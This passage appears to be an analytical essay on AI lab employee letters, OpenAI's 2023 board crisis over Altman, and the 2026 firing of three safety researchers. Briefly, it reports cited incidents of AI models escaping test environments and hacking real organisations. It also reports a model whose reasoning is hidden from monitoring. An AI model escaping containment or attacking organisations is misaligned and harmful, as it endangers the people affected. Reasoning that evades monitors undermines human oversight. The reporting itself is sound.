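Amodei was one of five Anthropic co-founders who signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who signed was publicly agreeing with the company and some of its most powerful people, whereas OpenAI employees who signed the "right to warn" letter in June 2024 were accusing the company of silencing its staff.

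The demand was also easy for a lab to accept. A slowdown that applied to every company would not give competitors an advantage, whereas a delay by Anthropic alone might lose it customers and reduce the value of its employees' shares. Someone could sincerely want a general slowdown and still oppose a delay by Anthropic alone. Anthropic had also argued in research published in June that the world needed tools to pace AI development, so its staff were supporting a position the company already held.

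Signatures from senior staff can put pressure on others to sign, but there is little evidence of that among ordinary staff. About 90% of Anthropic's employees did not sign, so a missing name would not have stood out as it did at OpenAI in 2023. The pressure may have been greater near the top, where a larger share signed. Mowshowitz observed that far more than 4% of the best-known people at the labs had signed.

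The letter's wording let people with very different views sign it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that the pace of AI development was not yet dangerous. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". Criticising an employer like this under a real name took more nerve than signing the letter. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, complained that the letter understated the danger.

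Signing alongside executives is also a poor guide to whether someone would oppose them later. Jacob Coxon signed the same letter as Amodei six weeks before resigning. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn had all signed it by name. One of them, Jasmine Wang, coined the term "pacing", according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Three of the seven people who had signed "right to warn" by name also signed this letter, and two of those three worked for Anthropic by then.

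### Do letters against leaders attract fewer names?

If opposing an employer is riskier than agreeing with it, letters against leaders should have fewer signatures, and more of them should be anonymous.

OpenAI fits the first prediction. When "We Will Not Be Divided" passed 450 signatures, only about 50 or 60 of them were from OpenAI. "Pacing the Frontier" had 330 signatures from the company on its first day and eventually 394.

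The letters signed by Google staff contradict this. Google employees provided almost 400 of the first 450 signatures on the February letter, twice as many as they gave "Pacing the Frontier" on its first day. In April, they wrote to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to keep the company's AI out of classified military work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). About 1,000 people signed that letter, a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026). Military work may matter to more of Google's staff than automated AI research does. Thousands of Google employees had also signed a 2018 letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

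The evidence on anonymity fits better. About half the early signers of the February letter hid their names, compared with 24% for "Pacing the Frontier". But most of the February signers worked at Google, where staff were unusually likely to sign anonymously even in July. If "Pacing the Frontier" had drawn eight Google signers for every one from OpenAI, roughly the February ratio, about 33% of its signatures would have been anonymous. The mix of companies therefore accounts for more than a third of the gap. The rest could reflect fear of employers, but the February signers were also defying the Pentagon, which was threatening Anthropic at the time.

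It is unclear whether the signers of the February letter were opposing OpenAI's leaders. They asked those leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands, and on 27 February Altman told staff that OpenAI would draw the same lines as Anthropic. Someone who signed that morning may have thought they were supporting him. By that night OpenAI had its own Pentagon deal, which made signing the letter look like a protest.

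Of the three letters, only "right to warn" clearly opposed the signers' employers from the start, and most of its 13 signers had already left. Former OpenAI staff also signed a 2025 letter opposing the company's restructuring. Its organisers told Goldman that none of them worked at Anthropic, presumably to show that they were not helping a competitor. People who have left seem readier to sign against a lab's leaders, but there are too few letters to show how much ties to an employer discourage those who remain.

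### What the letters changed

OpenAI and Google responded differently to the protests over military AI. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that OpenAI made its agreement hours after Altman told a staff meeting that one was emerging. The company seemed to accept terms Anthropic had rejected. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Altman later apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Customers had also boycotted ChatGPT, so the staff protests were not the only pressure on the company.

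Google signed a classified deal despite the April letter, and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, thought Google's terms gave weaker protection against mass surveillance than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract. Google's staff had supplied most of the signatures in February, but OpenAI made the concessions.

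Google staff had won a similar argument in 2018, when the company let its Project Maven contract lapse after an employee letter and several resignations. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs have since weakened employees' bargaining power, and competitors had already accepted similar military terms. The DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the recent deal or the letter.

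The effect of "Pacing the Frontier" is harder to isolate because many leaders agreed with it beforehand. The day after it appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter a week later, but *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) also cited AI models escaping their test environments and hacking real organisations. The sponsors of three state AI safety laws pointed to similar incidents in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Politicians might have acted on those incidents without the letter.

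Employees sometimes put pressure on management without producing a list of signatories. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal Slack messages to describe the politics behind Greg Brockman's cancelled donation. Outsiders cannot count the supporters or opponents in such a dispute, and usually never learn that it happened.

Such pressure has irritated some people in Washington. Sources told Curi that policymakers were frustrated with AI companies for sometimes opposing regulation and sometimes supporting it. It is hard for an official who wants a lasting agreement to work with a company that changes its position when its researchers object. But a White House official called OpenAI an incredible partner.

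## OpenAI, November 2023: a board removes a chief executive and loses

In the staff letter that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, nearly everyone who signed said they might leave within days, a threat that later staff letters did not make. Early press accounts of the crisis relied heavily on unnamed sources. The main participants have since testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, though most had interests of their own. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, records that Sutskever, who helped remove Altman, still owned a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

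### A year of waiting

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence against Altman, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In his deposition, he said removing Altman had not been feasible earlier. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The board began 2023 with nine members, so a dismissal needed five votes. By July the investor Reid Hoffman, the former congressman Will Hurd and Shivon Zilis had left. With six members remaining, a dismissal needed four votes. Altman and Greg Brockman would obviously vote no, so it required Sutskever and all three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. D'Angelo and McCauley had joined before Altman became chief executive, which fits the finding that such directors monitor more strictly,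 but Toner had joined afterwards and voted the same way.

At the outside directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct. He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought that Altman, if he learned of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

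In September 2022, Murati gave Altman a written list of criticisms, including that "constant panic" over projects and goals was causing chaos, according to Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). At the trial, she testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive. But she also said she had wanted him to remain chief executive, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported. She described her concerns as entirely about management.

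Sutskever did not check what Murati told him. The memo claimed, for example, that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job running the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Murati had heard this from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Sutskever testified that speaking to the people named in the memo "didn't occur to me", and that he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. The long memo the directors received therefore depended heavily on one person, Murati, who did not want the outcome it recommended.

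Toner and McCauley had other reasons too. Ortutay and O'Brien reported that Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause. She testified that the directors also worried he was trying to get his way by attributing to people views they did not hold, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a culture in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. She thought the board needed reliable information more than ever because the safety stakes were about to rise. Both also complained that Altman had not told them about important releases.

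### From Thursday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They told her that night. On Friday she called Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman, according to GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents. At noon the board published a statement that said Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

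The directors had also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours. So did Jakub Pachocki, a research leader, and a few other researchers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports that the two men were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

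At a meeting soon afterwards, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her point was defensible, since a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity might achieve that by closing a dangerous company. But employees listening to the executives could take it to mean that the board was willing to let their work and savings disappear.

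The directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. Sutskever recalled that this happened on the Saturday or Sunday, but he did not know which side had made the approach. He opposed the idea and remembered the other directors as more receptive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. OpenAI's lawyer, questioning Sutskever, brought up Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy and the marriage of Holden Karnofsky, who once led it, to Daniela Amodei. These connections gave Toner's opponents a way to portray the dismissal as serving a rival, but they do not show why she voted as she did.

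By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to register on Monday morning. On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who had tried to rehire Altman, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages between Sunday evening and Monday morning. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and that the employees' letter would not matter, because the board did not care if everyone quit. She then became the letter's first signatory. It said the board had undermined OpenAI's mission by the way it dismissed Altman, and threatened that staff would move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. The earliest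 reports on Monday put the number of signatories at about 500. Field puts the final total at more than 750, while some reports give 725.

Sutskever's name was among them. He had expected staff not "to feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), he testified that he changed sides because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt. Murati told Scott that the board seemed close to resigning and that Sutskever had signed.

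Sutskever's friendship with Brockman may also have affected him. Brockman said the two had been "joined at the hip" until the dismissal, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Sutskever had officiated at Brockman's wedding, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Brockman's wife, Anna, had pleaded with him to change his mind. He did change sides, but an OpenAI lawyer said at the trial that he had been estranged from Brockman and Altman ever since.

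On Tuesday, Altman discussed possible directors with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Scott gave one candidate a "strong strong no". GeekWire reported that an unredacted version of the messages later identified her as Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. Smith thought Larry Summers was too "mercurial" to decide Altman's future, but Altman said he would accept Summers. That night OpenAI announced a board of Bret Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo.

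The old board won some concessions. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman returned as chief executive without one and had to accept an investigation. But Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had joined D'Angelo in dismissing Altman, left the board.

### Altman, Nadella and the outside review

At the trial, Altman denied that the board had fired him for lying. He described miscommunication and a breakdown of trust, and ABC7 News reported him saying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal". He said he did not want to return at first, but decided he was willing to "run back into the burning building" for the mission and what the company had built. One condition was that the old directors leave and that a new, stable board "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice reported. This condition gave him a say in who would supervise him, though he also had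 good reason to refuse to work for people who had just fired him.

Nadella testified that the board should have contacted him before removing Altman and that he could not get a clear explanation from its members. He suspected "jealousies" and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He denied demanding Altman's return and said Microsoft had tried to stabilise OpenAI while preparing to hire its staff. He said he had been very worried that employees would leave "en masse" and that this would hurt both companies, The American Bazaar reported. In an earlier deposition he said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", GeekWire reported. But his text messages from that week show that Microsoft was helping to choose members of OpenAI's board, on which it had no seat.

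The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the former board had broken down. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. According to the summary, they had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, carried out a full inquiry or let Altman respond. They had not expected to destabilise the company.

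The finding about safety is narrower than it sounds. Sutskever's memo said that Altman had created an environment "not conducive" to developing safe advanced AI. A director can think that no particular product is dangerous and still believe that a chief executive's dishonesty will make future products less safe. Without the full report, outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed that point.

Nobody has ruled on whether Altman misled his board. Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the 2023 dismissal was justified. In May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They found that he had known of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, too long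 before his 2024 lawsuit to meet a three-year limit, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported. The judge agreed and dismissed the case, and Musk's lawyer promised to appeal.

### The share sale

OpenAI's employees held units that entitled them to part of its profits. When the board dismissed the chief executive, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of these units at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value earlier in the year. The dismissal put the purchase in doubt.

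According to press reports that weekend, some investors were considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero. A write-down changes only an investor's own accounts, so it would not have taken anything from employees directly. But other buyers would have seen it as a sign that the company might be worthless, and it would have made it easier for investors to back a new company led by Altman. The investors had little formal power over the nonprofit's board, and OpenAI had warned them in their investment agreement to think of their money as something like a donation.

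Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and unvested equity would cost about $25 billion. That is about $32 million for each of 770 employees, though senior researchers would have received far more than the average. The table shows what was at stake for a hypothetical employee whose units, at the tender offer's price, were worth $2 million vested and $4 million unvested.

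| Outcome | Vested units | Unvested units or replacement | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altman returns and the sale goes ahead | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI survives without him, but loses two-thirds of its value | $0.7 million | $1.3 million | $2 million |
| Staff move to Microsoft, which replaces only unvested units, and OpenAI collapses | $0 | $4 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI collapses and Microsoft hires nobody | $0 | $0 | $0 |

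With these numbers, the employee would rather go to Microsoft than stay at a weakened OpenAI, so the threat to leave is believable. Altman's return is worth the most to the employee, who therefore has a financial reason to make the threat and to hope not to carry it out.

Employees did not know of Microsoft's $25 billion estimate at the time. Most of them signed the letter on Monday, a day before Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match their compensation. The letter said only that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. The New York Times reported in February 2024 that the share sale had gone through after all, at a valuation of $80 billion or more.

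### Why almost everyone signed

Nobody surveyed the staff that week, so their motives have to be inferred from what some of them did and later said. The table lists what each of five explanations predicts and what evidence would help test it.

| Explanation | Prediction | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Staff with the most to sell sign first | Signing times matched to holdings |
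| Loyalty to Altman | Staff reject any other chief executive, even if their money is safe | A choice between Altman and a credible successor |
| Anger at an unexplained decision | Staff who know the board's reasons are less likely to sign | A group that heard the reasons before deciding |
| Fear of being the one who did not sign | Signatures surge once refusing looks risky | The result of a secret ballot |
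| Belief that the work would otherwise end | Altman's critics sign too | Reasons that staff recorded at the time |

Money mattered to some people. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that some employees had wanted to save the company because they were about to make a lot of money from the sale. An unnamed employee told Business Insider in December 2023 that long-serving staff with a great deal of equity had written the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday to ask them to sign. If money was the motive, these staff would be expected to act first, but they also had the closest friendships with Altman and Brockman.

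The imminent sale cannot directly explain all the signatures. Altman said in January 2023 that OpenAI had 375 employees. By November it had about 770, so at least 395 had joined during the year. Even if all 45 or so people who did not sign were newcomers, about 350 newcomers did sign. Under a one-year vesting cliff, few of them would have had any units to sell, though their unvested units still gave them a stake in the company's value. Sutskever, who had a great deal to lose, testified that he was not concerned about his equity that Saturday.

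Loyalty to Altman best explains why some people acted before they had much protection. Pachocki and several others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. Hundreds of employees later posted hearts online in support of Altman's return. But the letter asked for both the board's resignation and his reinstatement, so someone who mainly wanted new directors had no separate letter to sign. A signature is poor evidence of personal loyalty, since Murati's name came first despite her complaints about him.

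The board's silence angered people on both sides. Murati pressed the board for a fuller justification, and the letter complained that the board had never supplied written evidence for its allegations. Even Shear said, on taking the job, that the board had handled the dismissal very badly. But Murati, who had provided much of the evidence, and Sutskever, who had written it up, knew more about the reasons than any other signers, and they still signed the letter. They were in unusual positions, but their signing counts against the idea that an explanation alone would have kept staff on the board's side.

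Some employees may have signed out of fear. Business Insider's source said colleagues were under pressure to sign. After losing her board seat, Toner said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. The number of signatures rose from about 500 to more than 700 within a day. Later signers may have been waiting for others to go first, but people were also asleep when the letter began to circulate. Once Sutskever had signed and Microsoft had taken Altman's side, anyone who hadn't signed could reasonably expect to be working for Altman again by the end of the week.

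Of the explanations for why employees signed, the belief that OpenAI would otherwise collapse has the strongest sworn evidence. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety there and later testified for Musk, said she signed only because she feared colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati said the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", and Sutskever gave the same reason. All three had criticised Altman or had concerns about the company's direction, as we would expect if fear of a collapse led them to sign. But they are only three of more than 700 signers, and they were explaining themselves years later in court, where preventing a collapse is a more respectable reason to give than protecting a fortune.

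This belief could also be self-fulfilling. Staff feared that OpenAI would collapse because their colleagues would leave, and each signature made those departures more likely. An employee who thought the board was right might still have signed on Monday afternoon, because by then one more refusal was unlikely to change the outcome.

Staff on employer-sponsored visas had another reason to worry. A worker on an H-1B, a common American visa for skilled workers, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Threatening to resign was risky for them, but so was staying at a company that might soon have no staff. Microsoft's offer was especially valuable to them because it was an experienced sponsor. There is no public count of how many visa holders signed, but only about 45 employees did not, so if more than that number held such visas,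 some of them must have signed. They may have done so more because they needed a stable employer than because of any opinion of Altman.

 

The people who resigned on Friday had little protection and were probably the most loyal. Those who signed late on Monday had Microsoft's offer, hundreds of colleagues who had also signed, and good reason to think the board was losing. Loyalty and anger probably started the movement, while money, social pressure and fear of collapse helped it spread to almost everyone. The evidence does not show how many of the 725 signers acted from each motive, and many must have had several at once.

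### A legal power over assets that could leave

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the business. Nobody seriously disputed its right to dismiss the chief executive, and the law firm WilmerHale confirmed that right. But the directors also needed staff, capital and computing power, and they had no authority to keep any of them.

American employees can generally resign at will, but a mass resignation is ordinarily hard to organise because each person has to find a job and may lose unvested equity. Microsoft removed much of that difficulty by offering to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so they could leave together and keep their teams and chief executive. In the exit-and-voice game that Clark, Golder and Golder described, a protest succeeds when the protesters could leave and the other side needs them.

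Microsoft could also supply what those teams would need. It had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and built the supercomputers OpenAI used to train its models. Piedmont Exedra reported that their contracts gave Microsoft a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology, access to its know-how and the right to place 20 Microsoft employees inside the company. A Microsoft subsidiary could therefore have continued much of OpenAI's work, whereas a start-up founded by Altman would have had to begin again.

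Nadella had told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", and testified that he meant the technology. Losing OpenAI would still have hurt Microsoft. He said the worst outcome would be for the staff to leave and "go to our competition", so he had a strong reason to keep them together wherever they worked. If they had left, the board could have kept OpenAI's name, legal rights and existing models, but it would have had few people to run the models.

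The directors' independence from management helped them vote against Altman, but it also left them with few relationships among the employees they needed to persuade. Sutskever said he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and believed Toner lived in Washington for at least part of the time. Altman and Brockman, by contrast, could call people they had worked with for years.

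### Could the board have won?

Sutskever thought the process was "rushed" because the directors were inexperienced. They had reason to hurry and keep quiet, since Altman might have fought back or won over one of the four directors who voted to remove him if he had found out. Each extra person they consulted would have made a leak more likely.

The directors could have made some preparations with little of that risk. They could have written a detailed statement for staff, decided what to say about the share sale, and had a permanent successor ready instead of going through two interim chief executives in a weekend. Checking the memo would have been riskier, because it meant interviewing executives who might warn Altman. But without those interviews, Altman could have challenged many of the memo's claims as second-hand.

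Murati's support might have mattered most. According to Toner, Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." As a board member, Toner had reason to blame someone else for the failure. Murati had never asked for Altman's removal, and the board gave her less than a day to prepare to replace him. If the directors had asked her earlier whether she would defend the decision in public, they might have won her support or learned that they did not have it.

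A public explanation would probably have helped with employees who were angry mainly about the board's silence. It would also have exposed Murati as a source, perhaps invited a lawsuit from Altman, and started an argument over evidence that Sutskever had not checked. Nadella might not have accepted it, since California Insider reported that he was unconvinced by what the board did say.

Microsoft's response was the harder problem for the board. If Nadella had agreed beforehand to stay neutral for two weeks, Microsoft would not have been offering to hire the staff as a group, and the directors would have had time to present their case. But Nadella valued the team and worked closely with Altman, so he might have refused and warned Altman. The directors could then no longer have surprised Altman, and they might have lost the vote.

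## Resignations and dismissals of staff who raised concerns

Leopold Aschenbrenner was one of the few OpenAI employees who refused to sign the letter that brought Sam Altman back in November 2023. OpenAI fired him the following April, along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company accused both men of leaking information, but that it was not clear what information. They described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman.

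Aschenbrenner's account, as summarised by Mowshowitz, is different. He wrote a memo about what he saw as OpenAI's terrible cybersecurity and got no response. After a major security incident he shared the memo with the board, and OpenAI reprimanded him for it. He believes the company then looked for a reason to fire him and settled on a document he had shared outside the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), he sent the document to three outside researchers and described it as harmless brainstorming. He also says the company gave the memo as its reason for firing him instead of warning him. More than a week after he made his account public, OpenAI had not responded.

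If he is right about the memo, OpenAI's stated reason may have been genuine but incomplete. A company can punish a real breach of its rules more harshly because the person had already annoyed it. To tell whether that happened here, we would need to know how OpenAI treated employees who broke the same rule but had not complained to the board. Izmailov is the only public comparison, and it is unclear whether he had also raised concerns.

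### Three dismissals on 1 October 2026

On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model, and a technique called recurrent depth. Earlier models did much of their reasoning in text, which people and monitoring software could check for signs of trouble. Astra appears to do more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the research group Redwood Research, warned that this could be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

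OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak of its designs. In September, according to Free Press Journal, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, the company's security team called in three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It asked them to unlock their personal phones, then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages automatically. Some of the three had been writing to Greenblatt, reportedly with automatic deletion turned on.

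OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, and the Wall Street Journal broke the story the same day. Korbak wrote that he was called into a meeting with the head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. Forlini (2026) recounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* that a guard then took his badge and walked him out of the building.

On 7 October an unnamed OpenAI research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The next day the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of the company's advisory bodies. OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

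The same day, the authorities arrested another OpenAI engineer, who is accused of bugging an executive meeting room and has pleaded not guilty. The arrest came eight days after the dismissals, so it cannot have prompted them, although Free Press Journal puts it first.

### The allegations, one by one

| Allegation | OpenAI's side | The researchers' answer | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper contact with the evaluator METR | Korbak says OpenAI gave him this reason orally | Talking to METR was his job | His role is undisputed, but nobody has published the messages |
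| Signal chats with Greenblatt | It suspected them of passing on model designs | They shared no confidential information | Press reports of the chats, but not their contents |
| Reading an executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave her this reason | She had leftover access and opened one sensitive email by accident | Her own account |
| Sharing a board-level memo | Rumours inside the company | Nobody raised it with them | None |
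| Leaking to The Information | The article led to the inquiry | They were not the source | None that identifies the source |

METR and Redwood Research had investigated the Hugging Face break-in that summer at OpenAI's invitation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact inside the company. He says OpenAI gave him no examples of what he had done wrong and put nothing in writing. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations but did not link the pattern to METR. It told NPR the mishandling went beyond the work the three did with an outside evaluation group. These statements are compatible if contact with METR was one complaint among several, but they don't show how much that contact mattered.

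OpenAI says its policies are clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that "internal policies were being developed in real time" during the investigation. Both could be partly right. OpenAI's January 2026 policy already treated unauthorised sharing with outside evaluators as misconduct, but the company had given Korbak the job of dealing with one of those evaluators. The dispute therefore depends on what OpenAI had authorised him to share, and the instructions he received that summer could settle it.

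The allegation about the messages to Greenblatt is potentially the most serious, since a model's design is one of a lab's most valuable secrets. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. They also say they had no motive to leak to The Information, because its article undermined their efforts to get several companies to limit designs that are hard to monitor.

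Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who care about privacy use them too. For example, Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Altman to OpenAI's outside directors as a disappearing email. Suppose 80% of leakers and 50% of innocent safety researchers would turn on automatic deletion. An investigator who was 20% sure that someone was a leaker should become only about 29% sure on finding the setting turned on. The three also can't use deleted messages to clear themselves.

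Wang's case differs because it concerns access to information inside the company. She says that an executive let her use the executive's inbox for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access. IT didn't, and she could not log out herself. Her email program mixed the executive's messages with her own. When she opened a sensitive one by mistake, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. OpenAI could check this account against its records, which should show when she made each request and how many of the executive's emails she opened. It would be surprising to fire someone for one accidental click, but repeated reading after the recruiting work had ended would be a much better reason.

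The claim about a board-level memo is the least supported. The three had heard rumours at OpenAI that they had shared such a memo, and they believe the rumours are based on a mistaken assumption. No public evidence shows what the memo contained, who shared it or who received it.

OpenAI may have good reasons for giving so little detail. Describing leaked information can spread it further, and a specific accusation against a former employee can lead to a lawsuit. Confidentiality rules also restrict the three former employees, who might break them by publishing a message to prove it was harmless. Outsiders therefore have to decide whom to believe without seeing OpenAI's evidence, and possibly without seeing the former employees' evidence either.

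On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman 11 sets of questions. Constantin reported that they asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November, but it is not clear whether OpenAI answered. A letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply. California's attorney general can compel a company to produce documents, and he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the week of the dismissals, but his inquiry concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks.

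### A safety community that crosses company lines

The three asked OpenAI to embed outside evaluators as it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let safety staff talk openly with researchers elsewhere. The research leader "strongly" endorsed these recommendations in the memo, so the two sides agree, at least in public, that outside scrutiny is valuable. They disagreed about who decides what an outsider may hear.

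Before joining OpenAI, Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had been a founding member of Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour. Before the move, the three had also started a paper with researchers from across the industry, arguing that the ability to monitor models' reasoning was useful but fragile. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

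These researchers form a loyalty network that no single company controls. They write papers together, move between one another's employers and often trust one another's judgment more than their managers'. This benefits labs because an employee worried about a test result can ask the person who knows most about it, even if that person works elsewhere. An investigator from METR may also get franker answers from someone who shares METR's aims.

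Such contact with outsiders also creates a risk that OpenAI could reasonably take seriously. Greenblatt had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, then publicly attacked the company's new model within weeks. Anyone at OpenAI who wrote to him about Astra was writing to an expert whom the company had recently trusted with internal records, but who was also one of its harshest critics. Members of the same community also work for competitors, so a design detail shared in confidence for safety reasons could end up helping a rival.

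Reports said recurrent depth improved Astra's performance and hid more of its reasoning, so a researcher could hardly explain the safety problem without hinting at the secret design. Balesni was working on agreements between companies to keep models monitorable. The three wrote that he did this in discussion with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. A director who took part could confirm or deny that account. Even if the leaders approved of the project, they may not have approved of every message.

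Korbak represented OpenAI to METR, an outside investigator whose aims he shared. Boeing's authorised representatives had the opposite problem, because their ties were to the company they were supposed to check. If Korbak did tell METR too much, his closeness to it made him a poor guardian of company secrets but would have made him useful to the investigation.

The three present their conduct as loyalty to OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI had been "much more than a job" and that its mission had been central to their lives. Their letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that employees had posted in support of Altman during the 2023 crisis. They resemble the attached dissenters in Dominic Packer's theory, who challenge a group's behaviour because they care what happens to it. A manager who thinks loyalty means keeping secrets could see the same behaviour as working for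 someone else.

This explanation fits some people better than others. It may fit Korbak and Balesni, who say the company objected to their outside contacts. Wang says the reason she was given was the executive's inbox, which has no obvious connection with the wider safety community. But she was questioned in the same inquiry and dismissed on the same day.

OpenAI could have prevented some of the conflict with a clearer rule, such as a written list of topics Korbak could discuss freely with METR and a named person who could approve anything else within a day. The three have asked for written guidance on how staff may work with outside groups. Such guidance would also protect the company, since an employee who ignored it could not plausibly claim confusion.

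### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

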